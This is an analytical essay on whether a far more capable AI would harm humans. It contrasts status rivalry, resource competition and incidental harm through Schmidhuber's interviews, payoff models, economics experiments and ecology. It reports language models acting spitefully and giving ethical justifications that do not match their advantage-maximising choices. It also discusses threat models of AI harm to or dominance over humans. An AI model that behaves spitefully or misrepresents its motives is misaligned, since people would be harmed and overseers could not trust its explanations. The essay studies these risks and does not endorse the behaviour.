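# Status rivalry, resource competition and incidental harm: three routes to conflict between unequal agents

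## What is the argument that a far more capable AI would have no quarrel with humans?

The no-rivalry argument is that a far more capable agent has no quarrel with a much weaker one because the two are not rivals. Its proponents today mostly have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They argue that if machines one day outclass people as thoroughly as people outclass frogs, the machines will compete and cooperate with one another and leave people alone. Critics reply that a powerful agent can ruin a weak one without any quarrel, by taking what it needs or as a side effect of whatever else it does. Such machines do not exist yet, but psychology, ecology and the history of extinction offer evidence about how unequal creatures come to hurt each other.

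A capability gap is the difference between two agents in their power to achieve their goals. That power depends on speed, tools, numbers and organisation as well as cleverness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* uses "intelligence" in much the same sense, to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives the example that humans completely dominate other animals whenever their interests conflict. We can't infer what the stronger agent wants from the size of the gap, because two agents may have the same goals or different ones whatever their relative power.

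A superintelligent AI is one whose capability far exceeds that of humans. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* opens with an imagined computer that outdoes people at every kind of thinking and can also act on things around it. Without that ability to act, it would have little power to get anything. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) interviewed a pioneer of machine learning who called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and thought it very harmful as the dominant topic of debate. He may be right about the debate, but the no-rivalry argument is conditional. It concerns what such a machine would do to people if somebody built one, so we can assess it without deciding whether anybody will.

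### Schmidhuber's version

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist best known for long short-term memory, a type of neural network. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said he would be very surprised if AI did not become smarter than humans within a few decades. He did not think such machines would rule us. He expected them to be very interested in humans at first, as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would care much more about other AIs and would emigrate to space, where most resources are, including a billion times more sunlight.

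The interviewer then asked whether humans might go the way of the Neanderthals. Schmidhuber replied that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs, and that being smarter than a creature doesn't make anyone want to exterminate it. He said you should be afraid of somebody "when you share goals and have to fight for it," which is why man's worst enemy is another man. It is also why his best friend is another man or a woman, since people who share goals can either collaborate or compete, with love at one extreme and war at the other. He said AIs will be interested in other AIs, as frogs are interested in other frogs.

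He dismissed the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains. By his figure, a brain produces about thirty watts, and keeping its owner alive takes much more. That is a good reason for machines not to farm humans, but it isn't obviously comforting, because the same energy deficit is also a reason not to feed them.

Schmidhuber explained his reasoning more fully to the consulting firm BCG. He said that most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, because these are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians watch other politicians, and reporters watch other reporters. Superintelligent AIs, he said, will likewise watch each other and take little notice of frogs, humans and ants. He added that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the humans, but gave no source. Even if the comparison were exact, it would not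 settle much, because ants in general can flourish while many colonies are destroyed, and humans would presumably care what happens to their own group.

Schmidhuber has kept to this view. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told a Spanish audience that AIs that set their own goals will go to outer space, because most matter and energy is there and not in "our little tiny biosphere". In a podcast conversation transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he imagined people who upload their minds into computers and then have the chance to expand them enormously. In his scenario, the expanded minds ignore those who decline out of nostalgia.

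Schmidhuber's older interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, does not fit well with this argument. In it, he expected AIs to have many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with those of humans, and thought that the availability of physical resources would help decide which of them multiply and become dominant. One can reconcile the two positions by supposing that the competition moves off the planet before it does people much damage, but the size of the capability gap does not support that assumption about timing and place.

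### The argument in steps

Schmidhuber was talking to interviewers and did not set out premises. Put in order, with the missing pieces supplied as charitably as his words allow, the argument runs like this:

1. Conflict needs rivalry. One agent has reason to fight another only if the other is its rival.
2. Rivalry needs similar goals and comparable power. The two must be after the same sort of thing, and each must be able to get in the other's way.
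3. A large capability gap removes both. The stronger agent turns to other goals and other company, and the weaker one can no longer obstruct it.
4. So the weaker party is safe.

The second premise mixes two senses of "sharing a goal". Parents who both want their child to thrive share a goal, and one outcome satisfies them both. Two people who each want the last loaf in the shop also share a goal in a sense, but only one of them can have the loaf. Similar wants lead to enmity only in the second case, where there is not enough to go round. Schmidhuber allows for this, since he speaks of sharing goals *and* having to fight. He does not state the requirement of comparable power, so it must come from his examples, in which the creatures nobody bothers to fight are frogs and ants.

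Schmidhuber's examples also limit his argument. The interviewer had asked about Neanderthals, who lived much as the early humans around them did and were not far behind them in ability. By his test, the Neanderthals had every reason to be afraid. His reassurance therefore applies only to a party that is already far behind, as the frogs were.

In the third premise, a large gap in capability is supposed to remove both comparable power and similar goals. The first is easier to grant, since a large gap is a large difference in power. But an agent does not lose interest in land, energy or metals by becoming better at getting them. Human Progress, in defence of optimism, makes the general point that intelligence alone does not dictate goals. Schmidhuber needs the more specific claim that AIs will want resources that lie elsewhere. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he credits to himself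 "with Claude", also expects AIs to find much better energy in space and perhaps to leave most of the Earth to people. Yet he accepts that humans and AIs compete for land at present, and on his account they will remain competitors, however unequal, until the AIs leave.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Read strictly, the premise is close to a definition, since people who are not rivals over anything have nothing to fight about. It supports a conclusion about *safety* only if it means that *harm* requires rivalry, which is a much bolder claim and one that Schmidhuber does not defend. He even concedes a counterexample when he grants that humans are responsible for the "accidental extermination of a lot of species", including species we do not know exist. "That is true," he says, and adds that at least there will be no silly conflict of the kind in Schwarzenegger films.

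Schmidhuber's passing concession about lost species greatly weakens the argument. Those species met all its conditions, since they were no match for humans, most of them threatened nobody, and humans had no desire to exterminate them, but they still died out. After conceding this, Schmidhuber can claim only that the harm would not look like a war.

He could reply that humans wiped out many of those species in ignorance, whereas a superintelligent AI would hardly be unaware that humans exist. This reply has some force against accidents, where the agent would have acted differently had it known, but none where the agent knows and does not mind. These extinctions refute the claim that weakness makes a creature safe, but they do not show that the weaker party usually fares badly, since plenty of frogs are still here. How often weak creatures survive a strong neighbour, and what decides it, are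 empirical questions.

### Would curiosity or breeding fill the hole?

Schmidhuber's second reason for optimism is that AIs will find humans fascinating. According to Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), the description of a podcast episode, he thinks superintelligent AI scientists will want to understand their own origins and will therefore be motivated to protect life. This is in slight tension with the frog comparison and the no-rivalry argument, in which AIs pay humans little attention. The two claims are compatible only if the AIs are curious first and lose interest later, which is the order he gave in The Hindu. But in that case the protection ends once the AIs have learned what they wanted to know.

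Schmidhuber proposed building AIs with one overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything they observe. He argued that such an AI ought to value humans because they produce science and art, both of which reward a taste for simplicity. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, put to him in 2009 after a talk at the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky said the AI could do far better without humans. It could build vast numbers of devices that each generate complicated observations from a simple starting number and then reveal the number. Each revelation would be a new simple explanation, and the devices would supply them thousands or millions of times faster than people could. The objection succeeds against an AI with that single goal.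 An AI with a different form of curiosity might want to keep people around, but someone would have to specify that form and explain why an AI would have it.

Human Progress argues instead from the history of the machines. It says that natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures that destroy their rivals when they can, and that people wrongly project this temperament onto AIs. It compares AIs to dogs, which breeders have made docile by selecting against aggression for thousands of years. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety counters that competition among corporations and militaries amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Human Progress replies that humans still decide which AIs get developed and released.

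If that answer is right, it would offer more protection than the no-rivalry argument does, because a breeder can select for carefulness around people as well as a mild temper. But it depends on people controlling the machines, and a growing gap in capability might loosen that control. Human Progress also mentions the "gorilla problem", computer scientist Stuart Russell's term for the worry that humans may end up at the mercy of AI, as gorillas are at the mercy of humans despite their strength. Gorillas and frogs stand in the same relation to people, and a writer's choice between them seems to depend on the lesson he wants to draw.

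### Conflict and harm

Two parties are in conflict when their aims obstruct each other and both may act on those aims. Each can attack, threaten, bargain or give in. Chess players are in conflict, though neither gets hurt. Harm occurs when one party ends up worse off because of what another does, and it doesn't require conflict. A man who gives a stranger influenza on a train harms her, perhaps without ever learning that he did.

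The wider the gap in capability between two agents, the more easily one can harm the other without a conflict. Between equals, a clash of interests tends to become a fight because the side that stands to lose can resist. When a builder drains a pond, the frogs lose everything, but there is no war because they have no means of fighting back. A large gap can therefore prevent conflict by leaving the weaker side unable to take part.

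Some writers use "conflict" more broadly. Liron Shapira, debating the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, said that everyone lives on the same game board, so one agent's success may logically imply another's failure. Goertzel called this a very childish way to look at the universe. In Shapira's sense of the word, the first premise is false, because two agents can clash without being alike or evenly matched. If the universe has room for everybody's goals, as a defender of Goertzel might say, then people are safe because of that room, and the lack of rivalry is only a result of it.

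In a list of theses that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, Yudkowsky writes that an AI need not hate you to hurt you. His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could use the atoms in people's bodies, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer paperclips. Caplan agrees that AIs are not automatically nice. The thought experiment shows that an agent can have a reason to kill without having a rival, though it is not evidence about what real systems will do.

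Saying that an AI would have "no quarrel" with humans leaves a good deal open, because one agent can come to harm another by three routes. In status rivalry, one party gains from the other's lower standing itself, as when a clerk runs down a colleague in front of the manager to look better by comparison. In resource competition, both parties want the same limited thing, and what one uses the other cannot. Two drivers arriving at the last parking space, for example, are in this position. In incidental harm, the damage is a by-product of the agent's own project and gives the agent nothing, as when a man mowing his lawn kills a nest of young mice he never saw. Stephen Hawking's anthill in a region due for flooding, from a question-and-answer session that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, is an example of incidental harm.

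There is no reason to expect a capability gap to affect status rivalry, resource competition and incidental harm in the same way. Someone who no longer cares whether he outranks his neighbour may still compete with him for a parking space, and a bigger mower does not kill fewer mice. It therefore matters a great deal to the weaker party which of these routes to conflict a large gap closes, and which it leaves open or widens.

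## How can the three routes to conflict be told apart?

Status rivalry, resource competition and incidental harm can each deprive the weaker party of its food, home or life, so the cause of a loss can't be identified from its size. The three routes differ in what the stronger agent gains. A is the agent that does the harm, and B is the party that suffers it. x_A is the amount of goods A has, whether money, land, energy or anything else that comes in units, and x_B is the amount B has. A's payoff is the number A tries to maximize.

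A status rival wants goods and also wants to be ahead. Its payoff is

x_A + s(x_A − x_B)

where s is a positive number that measures how much A cares about its lead. If B loses one unit and A's own goods stay the same, A's payoff rises by s. B's loss is itself a gain for A.

A resource competitor has the simpler payoff x_A, but both parties draw on a fixed total T:

x_A + x_B ≤ T

If T is 10 and B has 4, A cannot have more than 6 until B gives something up. A wants the units themselves and does not benefit from B's poverty as such, so A would gain nothing if a fire destroyed B's four units.

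When A harms B incidentally, A's payoff is also x_A. A has no use for B's goods, but its project lowers x_B, and A gains nothing from B's loss.

Resource competitors and incidental harmers therefore both want as much x_A as possible, and both are indifferent to B, giving B's welfare no positive or negative weight. They differ only in their circumstances. A company that digs through a village's clay to reach coal has no use for the clay, so its harm to the village potters is incidental. If the company then opens a brickworks, it starts competing with the potters for clay, though its attitude to them has not changed. The name "indifferent agent" fits best where A has no use for B's goods, because indifference then fully explains the harm.

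Psychologists make a similar distinction in the theory of social value orientation, which sorts people by how they weigh their own outcomes against those of others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of language models in unequal simulated societies, describes three types. Prosocial agents consider the welfare of others, individualistic agents maximise their own payoff, and competitive agents maximise the difference between their payoff and everyone else's. The competitive type is a status rival with a very large s. Resource competitors and indifferent agents both count as individualistic, so this scheme cannot separate them. The researchers left the competitive type out of their analysis because, they said, their agents pursued their payoffs directly. This design choice leaves open whether any of the models cared about being ahead.

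### Three offers

Suppose that A receives three offers, one at a time:

1. Destruction: A pays 1 unit to destroy 4 of B's units.
2. Taking: A pays 1 unit to take 4 of B's units for itself.
3. A project: A carries out a project that is worth 2 units to A and costs B 4.

For the status rival, let s be 0.5. If it accepts the destruction offer, it loses 1 unit and B loses 4, so its lead grows by 3. Half of 3 is 1.5, and 1.5 less the price of 1 leaves a gain of 0.5. The other sums go the same way:

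| Offer | Status rival (s = 0.5) | Resource competitor | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Destruction | −1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 4) = +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Taking | 3 + 0.5 × (3 + 4) = +6.5 | −1 + 4 = +3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 3. Project | 2 + 0.5 × (2 + 4) = +5 | +2 | +2 |

The status rival accepts all three offers. The resource competitor accepts the taking and project offers but won't give up anything just to make B poorer. The indifferent agent accepts only the project, because it can't use the four units.

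The status rival gains from the destruction offer only if 3s is more than 1, so s must exceed one third. With s at 0.2, it would end up 0.4 worse off and refuse, and its three answers would match a resource competitor's. More generally, if one unit of payment destroys d of B's units, a status rival accepts whenever s is greater than 1/(d − 1). When one unit destroys fifty, an s of about 0.02 is enough. Capability does not appear in the payoffs, but it can change how much one unit destroys, and when that amount is very large, even a very slight wish to be ahead will do.

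Economists have made people the destruction offer with real money. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports that most subjects paid to "burn" other subjects' cash. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) describes experiments of this kind in detail. Groups of four, mostly students, won money by betting, and two members of each group also received an arbitrary gift. Each player could then pay to reduce anybody's winnings. The players could not see or talk to one another and decided only once, so they could not build reputations. At the highest price, giving up one unit destroyed four, as in the destruction offer. In one version, the computer carried out the choices of one player picked at random, and 48% of subjects across all prices chose to burn something. The burners who faced the highest price were willing to give up about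 89 pence on average to destroy about £3.55, which a resource competitor or an indifferent agent would not have done.

Not all the burners can be counted as status rivals, though. About 80% of them cut richer players' money at least as heavily as poorer players' money, a pattern that either envy or a dislike of inequality would produce. But in the experiments that allowed only burning, players who had received no gift cut gift money almost twice as heavily as money won by betting. A belief that gifts are undeserved can explain this difference, but a wish to be ahead cannot, because a unit of gift money puts its owner ahead by as much as a unit of winnings.

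In a further experiment, Zizzo charged players a flat fee to burn other people's money and, in some sessions, to steal it as well. Once a status rival has paid the fee, every unit it steals adds 1 + 2s to its payoff, so it should take everything. But the players left between about £5 and £12.50 unstolen on average, depending on how they had got their own money. The share of other people's money they burned fell from 20% to 8% when they could also steal. Some of the destruction seems to have come from people who preferred to steal when they had the choice.

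Other experimenters have excluded the status motive as far as they could. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend their own tokens to destroy five times as many of another person's, and the target might have earned the bonus by looking up a language model's answer. The researchers wanted participants to destroy tokens mainly because the target didn't deserve the money. The motive may be no easier to establish in machines. *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like behaviour in eight language models, reports an exchange in which one model, Qwen-3-30B, gave up four of its own points to lower its opponent's score. The researchers call this spite, but one exchange is weak evidence of how often the model would do it again.

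Anyone who accepts the destruction offer, with nothing to gain from it later, wants B to have less. The acceptance doesn't reveal why. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Their examples include vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to do harm. A little algebra shows how close these can come to status rivalry. The status rival's payoff can also be written as (1 + s)x_A − s·x_B. Dividing by 1 + s changes none of its choices, and with s at 0.5 it gives

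x_A − ⅓x_B

An agent that did not care about its rank, but resented each unit B owned a third as much as it valued a unit of its own, would answer every possible offer as A does. We can therefore tell from the three offers whether A gains from B's loss, but we need other evidence to explain why.

### Removal and substitution

Real agents rarely state their payoffs, but two questions about A can be answered without numbers. One is the removal test: would A be better off, or no different, if B had never been there? A resource competitor would be better off. If A and B share a total of 10 and B has 4, those 4 would be available to A in B's absence. An indifferent agent would be no different, since its project would be worth 2 with or without B.

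Whether a status rival, A, would be better off without B depends on which of them is ahead. If A has 3 units and B has 7, A's payoff is 3 − 2 = 1, and without B it would be 3. If A has 7 and B has 3, A's payoff is 7 + 2 = 9, and without B it would drop to 7, because A would have nobody to be ahead of. A status rival in the lead therefore has some reason to want B around, provided B stays behind. An agent that merely resents B's goods would prefer B gone in either case.

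The substitution test is whether A leaves B alone when it can get the same good elsewhere without giving up more. Suppose A can give up 1 unit to take either B's four units or four that belong to nobody. A resource competitor gains 3 either way, so it has no reason to take B's. A status rival gains 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from the unowned units and 6.5 from B's, so it still takes B's. It would give up to about 1.3 more units to do so, since each extra unit it gives up reduces both its goods and its lead and so lowers its payoff by 1.5.

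Suppose the indifferent agent, A, could use a second site for its project, equally good and with nobody living on it. A has no reason to prefer either site, and it may never consider the empty one. B's safety then depends on whatever breaks the tie, which might be a trace of concern for B or a sturdy fence. If the empty site is worth 1.9 to A instead of 2, A will choose the site that harms B, gaining 0.1 units while B loses 4. That 0.1 is the cost of sparing, meaning what A gives up by choosing a course that doesn't harm B.

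The substitution test also assumes that A takes one supply *instead of* the other. If A is a resource competitor that can get and use both the unowned units and B's, it will take both. Schmidhuber in effect claims that AIs would pass the substitution test when he points out that sunlight is abundant in space. That abundance would protect people only if sunlight in space were no harder for the AIs to collect than the Earth's, and they did not want the Earth's as well.

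The answers to both tests depend on what A believes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent intends the outcomes that help bring about what it wants, but not accidental side effects. The definition is based on the world as the agent believes it to be. If A wrongly thinks that B is emptying their shared well, A may drive B off to compete for water, even though there is plenty for both.

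Prizes for rank can make an agent look like a status rival when it isn't one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* points out that when a contest rewards ranking, one entrant may gain from another's failure. An entrant who cares only about the prize money may then sabotage the others. If the money did not depend on rank, he would have no reason to continue, whereas a true status rival would carry on. The same test applies to the clerk who runs down a colleague in front of the manager. If he is after the only promotion available, he is a resource competitor, and a second promotion would satisfy him. Macé and colleagues worry that if developers select AI systems that outscore others, the systems may come to value harming others for its own sake. They say that good tests for spite still have to be developed.

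### Ecology's table and economics' terms

Ecologists classify relations between species by their effect on each party. A plus means that a species does better for the other's presence, a minus that it does worse, and a zero that it makes no difference. Ansari, Sambamoorthy and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet*, set out the full list:

| Effect on A | Effect on B | Ecologists' term |
|---|---|---|
| − | − | Competition |
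| 0 | − | Amensalism, or one-sided interaction |
| + | − | Exploitation, which includes predation and parasitism |
| + | + | Mutualism |
| + | 0 | Commensalism |
| 0 | 0 | Neutralism |

Biologists can determine the signs with a removal test. Ansari and colleagues compare how fast a microbe grows with other microbes and alone. In their computer model of two mouth bacteria, *Streptococcus mutans* grows at 0.94 per hour alone and 0.52 with *Streptococcus parasanguinis*, whose own rate falls from 0.63 to 0.51. Both grow more slowly together, so the relation counts as competition.

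Resource competition matches the minus–minus row, and incidental harm matches amensalism. Status rivalry has no row of its own. Somebody who gives up 1 unit to destroy 4 of another's leaves both parties materially poorer, so an ecologist who counted only the goods would record the same two minuses as for competition over food. The taking offer still counts as competition, even though A gains 3 and B loses 4, which look like the signs of predation. The signs in the table compare life with and without the other party, and a single theft is only one episode in that life. A is worse off for sharing a limited supply with B, even on a day when it wins. If A wants B's own body, as a fox wants a rabbit's, A benefits from B's existence, and its reason for harm is no longer competition.

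The table lists effects, and the same effects can have different causes. Two species that share no food may still harm each other, for example because each helps to feed a predator that eats both. Effects can also cancel. Ansari and colleagues estimate that *S. mutans* loses about 0.74 per hour through competition with its neighbour but gains about 0.32 from substances that the neighbour releases. An agent that seems no different without B may therefore be both losing and gaining a lot from B.

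Whether two species help or harm each other can also change. Pringle (2016), in *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, describes an experiment by Hoek and colleagues on two strains of yeast, each of which lacks an amino acid that the other overproduces. The strains need each other when both amino acids are scarce, but compete strongly when both are plentiful. It is therefore safer to classify a particular harm at a particular time than to label two parties permanently as competitors.

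Competition and amensalism are also hard to tell apart when the parties are very unequal. *Asymmetrical Interactions between Ungulates and Phytophagous Insects* (Gomez and Gonzalez-Megias, 2002) reports a three-year field experiment with sheep, Spanish ibex and a leaf beetle that lives on a woody shrub. Ibex and beetles eat the same shrub, but almost all the harm falls on the beetles, because ibex swallow them along with the plant, while the beetles eat too little to make a real difference to the ibex.

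Economists have a corresponding term for each of the two material routes. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it prevents or reduces another's. A sandwich is rival, but a weather forecast is not. The term describes the good, not the relationship between the people who want it, who may be friends. Rival goods lead to resource competition only when there are too few of them. Sand is rival because a grain in one child's bucket cannot also be in another's, but two children on a long beach do not have to compete for it because there is enough for both.

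It makes sense to separate status rivalry from resource competition, even though standing can be seen as another scarce good. A's lead over B is x_A − x_B and B's lead over A is x_B − x_A. These always sum to zero, so one party can gain standing only if the other loses it. But a larger supply can end resource competition and can't end status rivalry. More sandwiches can end a quarrel over sandwiches, whereas if both parties receive a hundred extra units, each has the same lead or deficit as before.

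An *externality* is a harm to someone who has no part in the decision that causes it, such as soot from a factory on the neighbours' washing. In the project offer, for example, A gains 2 and B loses 4, so together they are 2 worse off, but A goes ahead because it considers only its own gain. Incidental harm is normally an externality, but externalities can also be deliberate. If a stranger burns a man's winnings out of envy, the man had no part in that decision either. Calling a harm an externality therefore doesn't establish whether the person who decided wanted to cause it.

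### Mixed causes and the victim's view

The three routes differ in what causes the harm and are not ranked by severity. B loses exactly 4 units in every offer. A status rival may be satisfied with a snub, while an engineer who has no dislike for the people in a valley may flood it and leave them with nothing.

One act can also have several causes. When A, the status rival with s at 0.5, takes four of B's units, its payoff rises by 6.5. Of that, 3 is A's net gain in goods. The rest is satisfaction at its larger lead over B, with 1.5 coming from A's having 3 more units and 2 from B's having 4 fewer. If A lost all interest in its standing, it would still gain 3 and would still take the units. This is a problem for the no-rivalry argument, because even if a large capability gap ends one motive for harm, B is no safer as long as another is enough to cause the same act.

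Weevil larvae grow inside acorns, which hoofed mammals eat off the ground. According to *Multi-trophic effects of ungulate intraguild predation on acorn weevils*, the mammals killed larvae by eating infested acorns and did not discriminate between infested and sound ones. The mammal and the larva are in resource competition for the acorn, but the larva's death is incidental because the mammal neither seeks it out nor avoids it. When acorns were scarcer, a mammal was more likely to eat any given larva. In disputes over cleared forest, one can likewise describe the loss of an animal's habitat as competition for land or as a by-product of farming.

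The mammals' failure to discriminate is useful evidence because it amounts to a substitution test. They had sound acorns within reach and did not prefer them to infested ones. A researcher can see this by comparing their choices, but the larva in the acorn cannot, and many other victims have much the same difficulty.

B usually learns of an offer only when A has accepted it. All three agents accept the project, so B cannot tell from that kind of loss which agent it faces. If A pays to destroy B's goods and keeps none of them, B can rule out simple indifference, but A may still be envious, think B's wealth undeserved or fear what B will do later. If B finds out that A refused such an offer, it learns only that A was unwilling to pay that price to leave B with less. A biologist can take one species out of the dish and watch the other, but B cannot apply this removal test to itself because it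 never sees how A fares in a world without B.

Asking A why it acted may not help either. In *neuralFOMO*, some of the language models justified their choices in ethical terms and stressed mutual gains, while their choices systematically maximised their relative advantage. The researchers could compare the explanations with choices made under several sets of payoffs, but a party that meets A once and loses 4 units has only A's explanation to go on.

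## Does rivalry over status require near-equals?

The idea that people envy their near-equals goes back at least to Aristotle. His *Rhetoric* describes envy as the pain we feel at the good fortune of our equals "because the other people have it", not because we hope to get anything ourselves. By equals he means people alike in birth, relationship, age, disposition, distinction or wealth. He says nobody competes with the dead, people not yet born, those who live near the Pillars of Hercules, or those who seem far below or far above them.

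Envy in this sense is a motive for status rivalry, since the envious man wants his neighbour to have less and expects nothing for himself. Aristotle contrasts it with emulation, which moves a person to get the same good for himself, whereas envy moves him to stop his neighbour having it. An emulator would refuse to give up 1 unit of his own to destroy 4 of somebody else's, but an envious man might agree.

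Aristotle's examples don't fully fit his definition. He quotes the saying "potter against potter", but two potters in one town also compete for the same customers. People who resemble each other usually want the same things, so near-equals tend to compete for resources, and we can easily mistake a quarrel over trade for one caused by envy. He also allows that people of high rank feel envy, because they have almost everything and think everyone else is taking what belongs to them, so they could envy people far below them.

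### Why distance might matter

David Hume, in *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, observes that people judge by comparison. The same water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one. In the same way, another person's happiness makes our own look smaller, and his misery makes it look larger. Hume notes that people nonetheless envy those slightly above them more than those far above them. A common soldier envies his sergeant or corporal more than his general, and an eminent author meets more jealousy from authors near his level than from hack writers.

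Hume argues that we compare two things only when some relation leads the mind from one to the other, and that a great disproportion breaks this relation. A Welsh horse looks smaller beside a Flemish horse, but not beside a mountain. Equal merit is not enough to establish the relation. Hume says a poet is unlikely to envy a philosopher, or a poet of a different nation or age. On this account, the weaker party is protected because the stronger one does not class them together. A large gap in capability makes that more likely, but other ties may still lead the stronger party to compare the two.

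In 1954, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their own abilities and opinions. As *Social Comparison Processes* summarises the theory, they first look for an objective measure, and if there is none they compare themselves with other people, preferably somebody close to them in the ability in question. Noba's textbook chapter *Social Comparison* adds that, for abilities, Festinger also saw "a unidirectional drive upward", a wish to keep improving. People with this drive would want to overtake somebody slightly ahead of them.

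The preference for similar people makes sense if the purpose of comparing is to learn something, because a result that everybody expected teaches very little. Information theory offers a way to measure this. If A beats B with probability p, the outcome carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For two equal players that comes to 1 bit, the highest possible value. It falls to about 0.47 bits when A wins 90% of the time and to about 0.08 when A wins 99% of the time. A chess grandmaster who beats a beginner learns next to nothing about his own chess. But these figures are averages. If a player with a 99% chance of winning loses, that one game carries about 6.6 bits, and it presumably hurts him more than a loss to another grandmaster would. Comparison with a much weaker party is dull only as long as the weaker party keeps losing.

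A defeat also hurts more when the outcome was in doubt. Aristotle says that the success of our neighbours and equals is a reproach to us, because it is clearly our own fault that we missed the good thing. People don't blame themselves for swimming more slowly than a dolphin, because they could never have matched its speed.

The status rival's payoff is x_A + s(x_A − x_B), where s measures how much A cares about its lead over B. If s is fixed, A gains as much from destroying B's last four units as from destroying the first four, so it never loses interest in B, however far ahead it gets. Aristotle, Hume and Festinger in effect add the assumption that s shrinks as the gap widens. But they are describing people, and an agent with a fixed s is conceivable and would be easy to program.

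### Rankings and basketball

*Ranks and rivals* (Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez, 2006) reports eight studies of how people treat a rival who is close to them in a ranking. In the first three, people ranked near the top, for example second and third, were more competitive and less willing to maximise joint profit with their rival than people ranked 202nd and 203rd. Both pairs are one place apart, so near-equality cannot explain the difference. People competed more when they were close to a meaningful standard, whether that was the top of a ranking, the bottom, or a qualitative threshold in the middle of a scale.

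In *Rankings, standards, and competition*, Garcia and Tor later separated doing worse at a particular task from losing one's place on the wider scale. Rivals near a standard became competitive only when they faced being passed in rank. If people mostly care about rank, this finding considerably strengthens the no-rivalry argument. The person in third place does not move up when number 203 drops to number 210, so he has no reason to push number 203 down. He would have a reason if he cared about the size of his lead. However, the main comparison in *Ranks and rivals* is between two pairs of close rivals. It shows that near-equality is not enough for strong rivalry, but does not settle whether rivalry requires near-equality.

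American college basketball offers a wider range of opponents. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, in *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), define rivalry as a relationship that makes a contest matter more to a competitor than its objective stakes would. This is closer to status rivalry than to resource competition, because it leaves out whatever the winner gets, though it isn't quite a wish for the other side to have lower standing. The researchers asked student sportswriters at the 73 universities in six major leagues to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their own team felt a rivalry with each other team in its league. They dropped writers who knew too little or disagreed with their colleagues, and two universities that sent only one response, which left 362 writers and 71 teams. Ratings from players and coaches at 11 of the universities were very similar to the sportswriters', with a correlation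 of 0.89.

Particular pairings of teams accounted for 50.4% of the variation in the rivalry ratings. Another 26.2% came from differences in how much rivalry teams attracted from all the others, and only 4.6% from differences in how much rivalry teams felt in general. Rivalry was stronger between teams with similar long-term records and between teams that had split their past games evenly. When Kilduff and colleagues put both measures into one model, only the even split still predicted rivalry, though they urge caution because the two measures overlap heavily. They suggest that people keep thinking about how a close contest might have gone differently, which fits the idea that a comparison is painful when the outcome was in doubt.

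Location mattered more than similarity in ability, however. The researchers started from a model that allowed for each team's own characteristics. When they added the distance between the two stadiums and whether the teams were in the same state, the model explained 32 percentage points more of the variation in rivalry. The evenness of past games added 7 points, and similarity in all-time winning record added 4. A team's fiercest rival is often its neighbour, which fits Hume's view that envy needs some relation besides nearness in merit.

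Most rivalry was mutual, but where it was lopsided, Kilduff and colleagues found that lower-performing teams tended to feel stronger rivalry towards higher-performing ones than the reverse. Oregon State's writers rated Arizona, a much more successful team, 8 out of 10 as a rival, while Arizona's writers rated Oregon State 1.75. The no-rivalry argument relies on this asymmetry, because the weaker party's safety depends on what the stronger one feels. But these teams all play in top leagues under the same rules, and the gap between Arizona and Oregon State is trivial compared with the gap between people and frogs. We can't tell from a study of basketball whether the trend continues that far.

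Rivals also treat each other worse outside the contest. According to LSE Business Review's *Whatever it takes to win* (2016), Ohio State students were four times as likely to deceive someone from Michigan, their university's main rival, as someone from Virginia or Berkeley. The researchers regarded those two universities as comparable but not as rivals, so again similar standing alone did not explain the worse behaviour.

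The political scientist William Wohlforth applied similar reasoning to states in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009). He argued that states fight over rank when the ranking is ambiguous, such as when one country leads in some respects and another in others. When one state leads in everything, the rest have much less to contest, so a world with one dominant power should see less conflict over status. The theory is hard to test because the modern world has had only one such period, after the collapse of the Soviet Union. His point about ambiguity also matters for AI, because people could still dispute who ranks higher if an AI were far better than them at mathematics but worse at plumbing.

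### Lording it over the weak

People also seek standing over others who cannot compete with them. Masters have long humiliated slaves, and high castes have long humiliated low ones. If status rivalry needs near-equals, this behaviour must have a motive other than status rivalry.

Hume noticed the difficulty. He says that the great take a double pleasure in their authority when they compare their condition with that of their slaves. He reconciles this with the case of the soldier and the general by saying that the comparison between master and slave is natural and presents itself. That is plausible, but it is a large concession, because it implies that the gap in rank does not stop the stronger from enjoying the comparison when an institution keeps two unequal people constantly in each other's sight.

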